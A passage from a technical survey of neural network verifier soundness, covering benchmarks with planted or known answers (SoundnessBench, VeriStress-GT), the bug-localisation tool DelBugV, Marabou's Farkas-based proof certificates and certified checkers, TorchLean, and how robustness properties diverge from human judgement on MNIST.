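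Agreement between tools is some further evidence that their results are correct. On ACAS Xu, for example, Vibecheck, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT all proved the same 139 properties. A programming mistake in one would be unlikely to affect the other two in the same way. But tools that use the same methods can share a wrong assumption. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both adjust the slopes of linear bounds, and both use Gurobi for some problems. If both fail to account for the same rounding error, they will report the same false proof.

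SobolBox received credit for 204 unsat verdicts in 2026, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and had only two incorrect results, even though it does not produce sound proofs. It runs the network on many inputs spread evenly over the permitted range, then uses optimisation to look for more extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it can answer unsat. The true range of outputs may be wider than the range it finds, and its developer, Sarthak Das, states that these verdicts are unsound.

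The same caution applies to the other four tools without incorrect results, especially to NNV and n2v, which include a statistical method. For Vibecheck, the next step would be to check that its code implements sound methods correctly and accounts for rounding. That is a lot of work for a program that an AI wrote in two months and can easily rewrite. Ladner and colleagues name a different long-term goal, which is to require a proof certificate with every unsat verdict. Users would then not have to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

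## SoundnessBench and VeriStress-GT: tests whose answers are known

Comparing verifiers exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. Researchers can avoid this limitation by building problems whose answers they know in advance. SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, contains false properties with hidden counterexamples, so any proof of one is an error. The properties in VeriStress-GT, by Troxell and colleagues, hold by construction, which means that any reported counterexample is wrong.

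### Planting a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues train networks to misclassify one chosen input but classify the inputs around it correctly, to keep a verifier's initial search from finding the misclassified one.

Each original input x in SoundnessBench is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label of 0 or 1. The property to verify is local robustness within a distance ε of x, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the original inputs, SoundnessBench plants a nearby counterexample x′, made by moving every number in x up or down by 98% to 100% of ε.

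Training minimises the sum of two losses. One makes the network misclassify x′. It is the average, over all planted counterexamples, of

max(0, right label's score at x′ − wrong label's score at x′ + λ), with λ = 0.01.

If the wrong label leads by 0.004, the loss is 0.006, and training widens the lead. At a lead of 0.01 the loss reaches 0 and the pressure stops. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier to find. (Their printed formula takes the right label's score at x, not x′. This looks like a slip, since the network misclassifies x′ only if the wrong label wins there.)

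The other loss comes from adversarial training on all the original inputs, with new perturbations from projected gradient descent in each round. The planted counterexamples pull the network the other way, so correcting the newest failure often brought back older ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this with a sliding window W, which holds the perturbations δ from the last 300 rounds. The loss for an input x with label y is

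average over all δ in W of cross-entropy(f(x + δ), y).

Both techniques help keep the planted counterexamples hidden. In tests on four convolutional networks with ten planted counterexamples each, an average of 5.8 to 10 stayed hidden when both techniques were used. Without the limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2, and with a window of one or ten rounds, none stayed hidden.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. All 260 planted inputs fooled their networks, but the attacks found counterexamples for 54 of the properties, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks in the final benchmark. These are hard to find because they lie in tiny regions. In one network with ε = 0.5, changing each number in the input by about 0.0003 was typically enough to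 restore the right label.

The other half of the original inputs, also 260, have no planted counterexample, and the attacks found none. Zhou and colleagues mix them in so that developers can't assume every property is false and pass the test by making the tool never answer unsat on the benchmark. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection, because developers could read in its description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, that every instance was sat. The inputs without a planted counterexample also show whether a verifier can prove anything about these networks.

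### A fault that two verifiers shared

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per question. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. The false proofs were all on three kinds of network:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 false properties) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
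| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

An average-pooling layer slides a small window over an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it at each position. The window's width is the kernel size, and the distance it moves each step is the stride. For a row of values p, q, r, s and a kernel size of 2, a stride of 1 gives the means of (p, q), (q, r) and (r, s), while a stride of 2 gives only the means of (p, q) and (r, s). The library auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated the stride as always equal to the kernel size. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without warning.

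Comparing these two verifiers would not have revealed the fault, because both relied on the same code. Zhou and colleagues, who include a leader of the α,β-CROWN team, sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the fault. Both verifiers now use the corrected version.

Marabou's errors are less well understood. No counterexample refuted its results on vision transformers in the 2023 competition, but tests with planted counterexamples revealed false proofs. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, though nobody has found the specific cause. The 2024 version avoided these false proofs, but it doesn't support the transformers and proved none of the ordinary properties of the Tanh networks.

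Zhou and colleagues also inserted faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see whether the benchmark would reveal them. They narrowed the input range and all the neurons' ranges by a fixed proportion, which makes the bounds unsound. On the four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when the ranges were 26% to 50% too narrow. When they made the verifiers discard new cases at random during branch and bound, the first false proof appeared only when 38% to 45% of those cases were discarded.

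They take these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that it can miss serious faults. A verifier with input ranges 20% too narrow would have passed, even though narrowing the range by more than 2% excludes the planted counterexample. This is probably because the verifiers could prove fewer than half of the ordinary properties of such networks, so a faulty verifier will often run out of time before it reaches a false proof.

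### Networks that are robust by construction

VeriStress-GT has nine constructors, programs that generate networks together with a reason why a property holds. One constructor generates networks whose first layers map the whole box of permitted inputs to a single point, so the remaining layers can be arbitrarily complicated without changing the label.

Another constructor uses paired biases. Two channels of a convolutional layer apply the same filter, so at each position in the image they compute the same number s. They then add different biases, b and c, with b greater than c. The network's score for the right label is

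Γ + average of [ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)],

where the average runs over all pairs of channels and all positions, and Γ is a positive constant. Every other label scores 0. ReLU never decreases, so no difference in the brackets is negative, and the right label leads by at least Γ for every possible input.

This proof takes one line, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately can't use it. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1. Interval bounds allow the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 0.9, which gives a difference of −0.9. The tightest straight-line bounds give −0.405. Splitting at s = −0.1 settles this pair, because the lower bound is then 0 in both cases. But the network averages many pairs, 32 if it has two pairs of channels and 16 positions. With Γ = 0.05, the verifier has to settle 29 of them before Γ is larger than the error that the other three can add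 to the average. If no split settles more than one pair, that takes 2²⁹ cases, or about 540 million. Adding pairs or reducing Γ makes the problem harder without changing the answer.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems from the nine constructors, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Verifier | Proved | False alarms | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
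| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false alarms to numerical tolerances. One constructor uses a mixed-integer program like MIPVerify's to compute a network's exact robustness radius, which is the size of the smallest input change that makes another label score as high as the predicted one. It then sets the test radius slightly smaller, so that no counterexample exists. At 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers still reported counterexamples. An input tolerance of a thousandth of the exact radius is enough for a verifier to accept a point on the true boundary.

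The answers are less certain for some of these problems. The exact radius comes from a solver, and most solvers have tolerances too. The resulting error hardly matters at 0.999 of the radius, but it could matter for the problems that go to 0.9999 or closer. For the 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues used a numerical search from 50 random starting points to check that the box doesn't touch the decision boundary. Such a search can miss an intersection, so these 22 labels are well tested but not proved.

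### The last "or" condition

A set of true properties can't expose a false proof, because unsat is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof only when they built a separate set of problems with a radius larger than the exact one, so that counterexamples had to exist.

The fault was in how a verifier handled "or". For a classifier with five labels whose right answer is 0, a counterexample is an input on which label 1, 2, 3 or 4 wins. The verifier checked these four conditions one after another with a mixed-integer program but returned only the result of the last check, so it wrongly returned unsat when label 2 could win but label 4 could not. The developers have corrected it to return sat as soon as one condition can be met, unsat only if all of them are impossible, and "unknown" otherwise. The paper does not name the verifier because of anonymous peer review.

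SoundnessBench could not have exposed this fault because its networks have only two labels. With only one possible wrong label, there is no "or" for a verifier to mishandle.

### Measuring why a problem is hard

A timeout doesn't tell developers what to improve. Troxell and colleagues therefore compute five quantities for each problem, which they call its difficulty profile:

- the smallest lead of the right label among sampled inputs
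- the relative gap between that lead and the lower bound from interval arithmetic
- the share of neurons that the interval bounds leave undecided
- the number of clearly different gradients among the samples, on a logarithmic scale, which indicates how many linear pieces the network has there
- the effective number of inputs that affect the lead, which is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally

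For a single pair with the numbers used above, the smallest lead is 0.05 and the interval bound is −0.85, so the relative gap is 0.9/0.05 = 18. In one older benchmark of handwritten digits, the last 16 of 90 problems had gaps above 200,000, which suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle. In another benchmark, seven problems that at most two verifiers could prove had more than 1,000 effective inputs. These are correlations, and Troxell and colleagues don't claim that the profile fully explains running time. Developers can still use it to choose tests, for example problems with large gaps to test a new method of tightening bounds.

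ReluSplitter, described in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, makes existing problems harder by altering the network so that more neurons are undecided, without changing the answer. The answers to the harder problems are therefore only as reliable as those to the original problems.

### From a wrong answer to its cause

A developer who knows that a verifier gave a wrong answer still has to find the faulty code, which is difficult when the network has hundreds of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work. It takes the failing problem, the faulty verifier and a second verifier that gives the right answer. It then simplifies the network step by step, keeping a change only if the two verifiers still disagree.

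DelBugV's most effective simplification uses a counterexample to make a layer linear. In an example from the paper, the inputs to three ReLUs are 4, 2 and −2 on the counterexample. DelBugV removes the first two ReLUs, which don't change these positive inputs, and replaces the third with 0. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one. The network's output on the counterexample is still 5, although its output on other inputs may change. DelBugV also merges pairs of neurons within a layer.

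Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, 11 of them on ACAS Xu networks. On average, it removed 96.8% of the neurons. Six of the 13 networks shrank to an input layer and an output layer with no ReLUs. A verifier that is wrong about such a network has a fault that doesn't depend on its treatment of ReLUs, which rules out much of the code. But the simplified problem may trigger a different fault from the original. The second verifier may also become the one that is wrong, so Elsaleh and Katz suggest using several reference verifiers.

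A developer using SoundnessBench might not need a second verifier, because an unsat result is wrong if the simplified network still misclassifies the planted input.

ACT checks for faults inside the computation by comparing its bounds with sampled values, a method that Ladner and colleagues attribute to a 2026 paper by Liu and Sui. A single run can be enough to catch a gross error. If a verifier averages the wrong pixels, for example, the run may give a value far outside its bounds. Bounds that are in the right place but too narrow are harder to catch. A neuron that adds 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a true range of −100 to 100, but a million random samples would typically stay within about −30 to 30. A verifier that computed a range of −50 to 50 would therefore almost certainly pass.

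### How much a passed test is worth

SoundnessBench's 206 planted counterexamples are not independent tests. Verifiers mostly got either all the problems on a given network wrong or none of them, because a fault usually affects a type of layer, not a particular input. The variety of networks therefore matters more than the number of problems, and the 26 networks use only nine designs. One of those designs exposed the pooling fault because it had a stride that differed from its kernel size.

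A verifier can also avoid false proofs by proving very little. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the average-pooling and Tanh networks, but it didn't prove any of the ordinary properties there either. Its lack of false proofs is better evidence of soundness on the networks with fully connected layers, where it proved 15% to 45% of the ordinary properties.

Planted counterexamples also become less useful as searches improve. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the verifiers found few of them. The 2026 competition used a newer version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 questions. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the questions and Vibecheck for 39. SuperSimple, which searches only by projected gradient descent, found none, so the attack that the training was designed to defeat still fails to find them. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks against each new attack that verifiers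 adopt.

The networks are small, with at most 75 inputs in the original benchmark. Zhou and colleagues defend this by comparing the benchmark to fuzzing, in which programmers test software on many simple artificial inputs. Larger networks would mostly make verifiers time out, which reveals no faults. That is a good reason to test ordinary code on small networks, but they may not expose faults that depend on size, such as accumulated rounding errors.

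The test can miss rounding errors for another reason. Its networks are trained to give the wrong label a lead of 0.01, which is thousands of times larger than the errors that Jia and Rinard exploited. A verifier that doesn't account for rounding correctly could still pass every test case. The benchmark also doesn't vary the number format or the order of operations, which trigger the hidden behaviour in the networks of Szász and colleagues.

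Researchers can also prove that a verifier's rules for computing bounds are sound, instead of testing more examples. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and a program that checks them. When its developers inserted random mistakes, such as a minus sign for a plus or an upper bound for a lower one, the program detected unsoundness in every type of operation they tried, usually in less than a second for simple operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a related tool, ProveSound, which checks rules on a symbolic network that represents every network up to a chosen size. A successful check covers all of those networks, which no list of examples can do. But it covers only the rules as written in the tool's language, so a verifier that implements the same rules in its own code can still contain a mistake like the one with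 "or".

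## Marabou's proof certificates: checking each answer separately

Tests with known answers can expose a faulty verifier, but they can't confirm that a particular unsat verdict is right. To make that possible, the verifier has to supply evidence with the verdict, as it already does for sat by giving a counterexample. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such evidence to Marabou. They knew of no other neural network verifier that offered it at the time.

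### Adding inequalities to get a contradiction

The evidence relies on a theorem about linear inequalities, the Farkas lemma. Suppose someone asks for numbers x and y that satisfy both of these:

- x + 2y ≤ 3
- −2x − 4y ≤ −10

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −4, so no such numbers exist. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a complete proof. The Farkas lemma guarantees a proof of this kind whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Some nonnegative multipliers always make the variables cancel and leave the false statement that 0 is at most a negative number. Finding the multipliers can take a long computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

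Marabou uses a version of Farkas' lemma for equations whose variables have ranges. It multiplies each equation by a number, which may be negative, and adds the results. If all the equations hold, the sum must be 0. If the largest value the sum can take within the ranges is below 0, the equations have no solution there. The list of multipliers is a Farkas vector. Finding it adds little work to the simplex method, because each pivot already adds multiples of equations to one another and Marabou only has to record the multiples.

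The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the vector. Any vector that gives a negative maximum is a valid proof, even if rounding has changed its entries. Rounding in Marabou can make a certificate invalid, but a checker that calculates exactly will then reject it.

### One vector for each case

ReLUs aren't linear, so one Farkas vector is usually not enough for a proof. Marabou splits the problem into cases, and its proof is a tree with a node for each split. Each leaf is a case that Marabou ruled out without splitting it further, and normally holds one Farkas vector.

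Isac and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons in a row. The first has the input p = x₁ − x₂ and the output a = ReLU(p). The second has the input q = −2a, and its output is the network's output, y = ReLU(q). The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The proof has three leaves:

1. The first neuron is off, so p ≤ 0. Multiplying x₁ − x₂ − p = 0 by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + p = 0. The left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, which is a contradiction.
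2. The first neuron is on and the second is off, so y = 0. This is outside the range for y, and the leaf needs no vector.
3. Both neurons are on, so a = p and q ≥ 0. Multiplying x₁ − x₂ − p = 0 by −2, −2a − q = 0 by 1 and p − a = 0 by −2, then adding, gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − q = 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, again a contradiction.

The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the question, that every split covers both states of a ReLU, and that every leaf leads to a contradiction. It does not search, and it avoids division, one of the operations that make simplex sensitive to rounding.

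Marabou also narrows the variables' ranges as it works, often thousands of times. For each variable, it keeps one vector that justifies the current lower bound and another that justifies the current upper bound. When a tighter bound follows from the equations, Marabou updates the corresponding vector instead of storing a separate proof.

Bounds derived from a ReLU need separate rules because no sum of equations can produce them. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou records each such step as a lemma containing the rule it used and a vector that proves the starting bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

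### 77 bad leaves out of 1.46 million

Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It answered unsat to 113 of the 180 questions, and the proof trees for those answers had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, about one in 19,000. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 questions. Most of the others had a few rejected leaves, but one had many, perhaps because its equations contained very small coefficients.

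The researchers then gave each of the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that is slower but uses more exact arithmetic. It proved each one unsat in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its certificates were wrong. This is reassuring about simplex-based verifiers on ordinary networks, although nobody had built these networks to provoke rounding errors. It also suggests using a fast verifier for most cases and a slower, more exact solver for the few whose certificates fail.

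Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the questions. Isac and colleagues hadn't yet added proof production to all of Marabou's methods for narrowing ranges, so they ran the experiments with the unsupported methods switched off. The 5.7% doesn't include any time lost by running without those methods.

### A checker that people can trust

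The first checker was part of Marabou itself. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is written in C++ and calculates in floating point. The checker is smaller than the verifier and so easier to inspect, but it could still accept a bad vector if rounding turned a maximum slightly above 0 into one slightly below.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). Imandra calculates with exact fractions, and people can prove theorems about the same code they run. On proofs from ACAS Xu, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, but took less than 40 minutes on each example.

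The next version, Imarabou, came with machine-checked proofs of its most important steps. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) proves in Imandra that if the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. It also proves that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that all eight of Marabou's ReLU rules are valid. It leaves the final theorem for future work. That theorem would combine these results to show that if the checker accepts the whole tree, the answer to the whole question is unsat.

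Imarabou is also slow. On 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker took an average of about 0.05 seconds and Imarabou about 106 seconds, over 2,000 times as long. Marabou needed less than a second to find each proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures chosen to make the code easier to reason about. If they are right, a faster version could keep exact arithmetic.

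### Making the proofs smaller

Large proofs use a lot of memory. When Isac and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu experiments in 2025 with 16 gigabytes of memory, the proof-producing Marabou ran out on 57 of the 180 questions. Much of what it stored was unnecessary, because Marabou records every ReLU lemma immediately, before it is clear which ones the proof will use.

Their remedy has two steps. The first traces which lemmas each leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. The second looks for lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. For example, take again the small network with a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(−2a), c = ReLU(a) and y = b + 2c, with both inputs between 1 and 2. The question is whether y can be −1 or less. If z is the input to neuron c, one Farkas vector gives

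−a + z − 2b − 4c + 2y = 0.

Suppose Marabou has derived the lemma z ≤ 0. Since a, b and c are never negative and y is at most −1, the left-hand side is at most −2. Without the lemma, z can be as large as 1, so the maximum rises to −1. That is still below 0, so Marabou can delete the lemma.

The table gives averages per question before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of vectors:

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time (seconds) | Verification time (seconds) |
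|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | 266 → 295 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | 87 → 93 |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
| MaxLeaky (other activation functions) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |

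On the CORA networks, checking a proof had taken longer than finding it. On ACAS Xu, with the first step alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and proved 107 properties instead of 82, although 29 questions reached the five-hour limit. With both steps, it proved 104 and ran out of memory 11 times.

Even so, the method works only for small networks. Isac and colleagues included all four VNN-COMP benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. The largest network in them had seven layers of 250 neurons.

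One way to certify larger networks is to prove the property for a smaller one. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose merging neurons that have similar ranges. Suppose one neuron's value lies between 0.2 and 0.3, another's lies between 0.25 and 0.35, and both feed into the next neuron with weight 1. Their combined contribution lies between 0.45 and 0.65, so the smaller network can drop both and give the next neuron a bias that may take any value in that range. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that its possible outputs include every output of the original. Any verifier can check the smaller network first, and the proof-producing one is needed only after an unsat verdict. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and had not yet evaluated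 it.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) concentrates on the form of the certificates. A solver may calculate in floating point, but it has to export its multipliers as exact fractions. The checker confirms that none is negative, that the variables cancel exactly and that the remaining number has the right sign. The same format can justify a derived bound. For example, given x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3, the multipliers 1 and 2 prove that x + 2y ≤ 8. Gokavarapu also proves that with d variables, a contradiction never needs more than d + 1 of the inequalities. This limits the size of each leaf, but not the number of leaves. The format is stricter than Marabou's. If a solver exports 0.333333 where the proof needs ⅓, the variables don't cancel and the checker rejects the certificate.

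### Proving the certifier itself correct

Some tools are simple enough that people can prove the whole program correct, which makes certificates unnecessary. Lipschitz-based certification is a good candidate, since it only computes the Lipschitz bound L and compares the label's lead with Lε.

Simple programs can still be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to fool an earlier certifier of this type. For the first, they took a digit classifier that was 98.45% accurate and not trained to be robust, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug in handling small weights made the certifier compute values of L that were far too low. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the test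 images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

The second fault was in the final comparison. If all the output scores were equal, the certifier declared the result robust at any radius, and an attacker could search for an input that produced such a tie. The third was a rounding error that gave L = 0 for networks with tiny weights. The method for computing L was also unsound in principle, because it approached the true value through estimates that could be too low.

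Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against its specification. The program calculates in exact fractions and uses a method whose estimates of L are never too low. The specification is the definition of robustness, which requires that no input within the radius get a different label. The proof covers both the calculation of L, which happens once per network, and the check of each output.

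This result is stronger than a proof on paper because it rules out coding mistakes like those found in the earlier certifier. But the specification describes a network that computes in real numbers, and Murray later found false certificates from this certifier when the network ran in floating point.

### Defining the network in Lean

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, puts the network and the checker in the same system. Developers define the network in the proof assistant Lean, in a PyTorch-like style. The definition becomes a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, train it and compute bounds. For networks defined this way, the verifier doesn't need an exported copy that might behave differently.

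TorchLean can also check certificates from outside programs. A certificate in the style of α,β-CROWN contains the neurons' ranges, the linear bounds, the slopes α and a record of which neurons a split has fixed as on or off. Lean recalculates the bounds with these values, without having to repeat the search for good slopes, and accepts the certificate only if the results agree.

In a test on 30 questions about digit classifiers, a graphics card program computed bounds good enough to prove 13 properties in 7.7 seconds. Lean's own bound calculations proved six in 14.2 seconds. George and colleagues don't count the graphics card's results as verified until Lean has replayed them. Even Lean's six proofs have a gap, because the test used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, and Lean's logical core can't reason about how these behave.

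TorchLean also includes a bit-level model of single-precision arithmetic that Lean can reason about, but it is far slower than PyTorch. One step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. George and colleagues therefore also provide fast GPU code and state as an assumption that it agrees with the Lean definitions.

### Why the fastest tools rarely produce proofs

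α,β-CROWN could in principle attach a certificate to every unsat verdict, since the final slopes and multipliers determine each bound. The difficulty is the amount of data and the work of checking it. The verifier bounds many cases at once on a graphics card and can forget each one as soon as its bound reaches 0. A proof would have to keep the data for all of them. Each neuron's range also depends on a bound calculation of its own, and the checker has to repeat those calculations too. If it does so in exact arithmetic on an ordinary processor, it loses the speed that made the method attractive.

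Every new technique also needs its own proof rule. Elboher and colleagues note that Marabou has to switch off optimisations that its proof mechanism doesn't support. α,β-CROWN would need rules for its cutting planes and for the problems it passes to Gurobi. Its developers have little incentive to write them while VNN-COMP awards the same 10 points with or without a certificate.

Statistical verifiers are even further from producing checkable proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that certificates for their results will require formal libraries for probability theory, whereas Marabou's certificates need little more than linear algebra.

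### Proofs written by language models

One reason to use certificates is that verifying the verifier itself is difficult. Desmartin and colleagues considered this nearly infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Tobler and colleagues estimated that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

Language models can now do much of the proof writing. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his work on rounding, including for the proofs in Rocq. He audited the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems, and relied on Rocq to check the proofs.

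"Close to infeasible" may therefore be too pessimistic now, at least for a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. But Murray's proofs cover the theory of a much simpler tool, not its code. A soundness proof for a whole verifier has to show that the code's mathematical conclusions are right even with rounding errors. It would also have to cover the graphics-card libraries that α,β-CROWN uses, and Gurobi, whose code isn't public.

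For now, the best use of AI-written proofs may be to produce a fast, fully verified checker. A checker is a much smaller program than a verifier, and Desmartin and colleagues have already proved many of the necessary lemmas. It would also last longer, because developers constantly change their verifiers and would have to update any proof about the code, while the same checker could check certificates from every new version.

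### What remains trusted

Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof. The certificate doesn't cover this preprocessing, so users still have to trust it. If a bug there narrowed an input's range from 0–1 to 0–0.9, the checker could accept a valid proof that covers only the narrower range. Isac and colleagues planned to extend the proofs to this step.

Reading the files is another weak point. In TorchLean's test on digit classifiers, a Python program translated the network and the property into a form that Lean could read, and no proof covers that translation. The checker can catch mistakes only in what it receives. If a verifier like the one that Troxell and colleagues tested proves only the last of several "or" conditions, the checker will notice if it has the complete property. But if the verifier passes on only that last condition, the certificate will look complete.

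The checker also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so even checking with exact fractions doesn't make the certificate valid for a network that rounds. The checker also takes the property as given. If an engineer enters a distance in metres where the network expects feet, Marabou can prove the resulting property and Imarabou can confirm every leaf, but the aircraft may still turn the wrong way.

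## Correct proofs of the wrong property

A correct proof may establish a property other than the one people need. Researchers found such errors in two of the field's standard examples by using evidence from outside the proof. They asked people which digit an image showed, and they used the ACAS Xu networks to steer aircraft in a model of flight.

### The digit changes but the label stays

Local robustness makes sense as a requirement only if all images within distance ε of the original show the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by trying to turn one digit into another without changing any pixel by more than ε.

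Their program takes a test image, for example an 8, and compares it with images of the other digits, which it may shift or rotate slightly. It then changes the 8 as much as ε allows to make it resemble the closest one. The program produced 100 images for each value of ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a digit other than the original:

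| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Digit changed, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

All the raters gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% of them agreed on each of the other two. Another version of the attack could change pixels by any amount but had to change as few as possible. It altered the digit in 55% of cases, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

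One of the tested networks, produced by certified training, was proven robust at ε = 0.4 on 87% of the MNIST test images. It assigned the original label to 96 of the program's 100 images for that radius, but its labels matched the raters' only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

Tramèr and colleagues found no fault in the proof. The proof guarantees that the network gives the original label to every altered image within the certified distance. If one of these alterations turns an 8 into a 3, the network is certain to answer "8" and be wrong, yet this counts as a success when certified accuracy is measured.

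### Why distance is only a stand-in

At ε = 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a new stroke of brightness 0.4 can appear on the black background, which is often enough to make a different digit. At ε = 0.5, every image could turn into the same uniform grey, so no network could be robust at that radius on images of two different digits. Yet an ε of 0.4 still excludes many images that look the same to a person, because moving a digit sideways by one pixel may change pixels along its edges by nearly 1.

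Choosing a better ε doesn't solve this. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently is at distance 0.35 from the original, and another image at distance 0.9 still looks like the original. A radius above 0.35 requires a wrong answer on the first image, but a smaller radius leaves the second unprotected. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label is closer than every image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one known example of each digit and choosing the nearest. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

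A network this insensitive can still do well on the test set because MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Crude features therefore predict the label better than they would for handwriting in general. One such feature is the number of pixels brighter than ½, which helps to identify an 8. A change of 0.4 can't push a black or white pixel past ½, so a network that relies on this count is robust and accurate on the test images, and fails only on images outside the data set.

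Networks trained to be robust also did worse than an ordinary network on images whose digit had changed. When the program made such images at a radius of 0.4, the ordinary network agreed with the raters 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Even networks trained for a radius below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the ordinary network. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

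The same mismatch exists for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same Euclidean length to the original photograph. The noise was imperceptible, but a robustness property based on this length must cover both changes or neither. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 per colour value reliably fooled people. The certified networks in VNN-COMP use radii of 2/255 and 8/255, so their guarantees probably don't cover many images of something else, but they also leave out most of the changes that a person would ignore.

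### Collisions that the properties allowed

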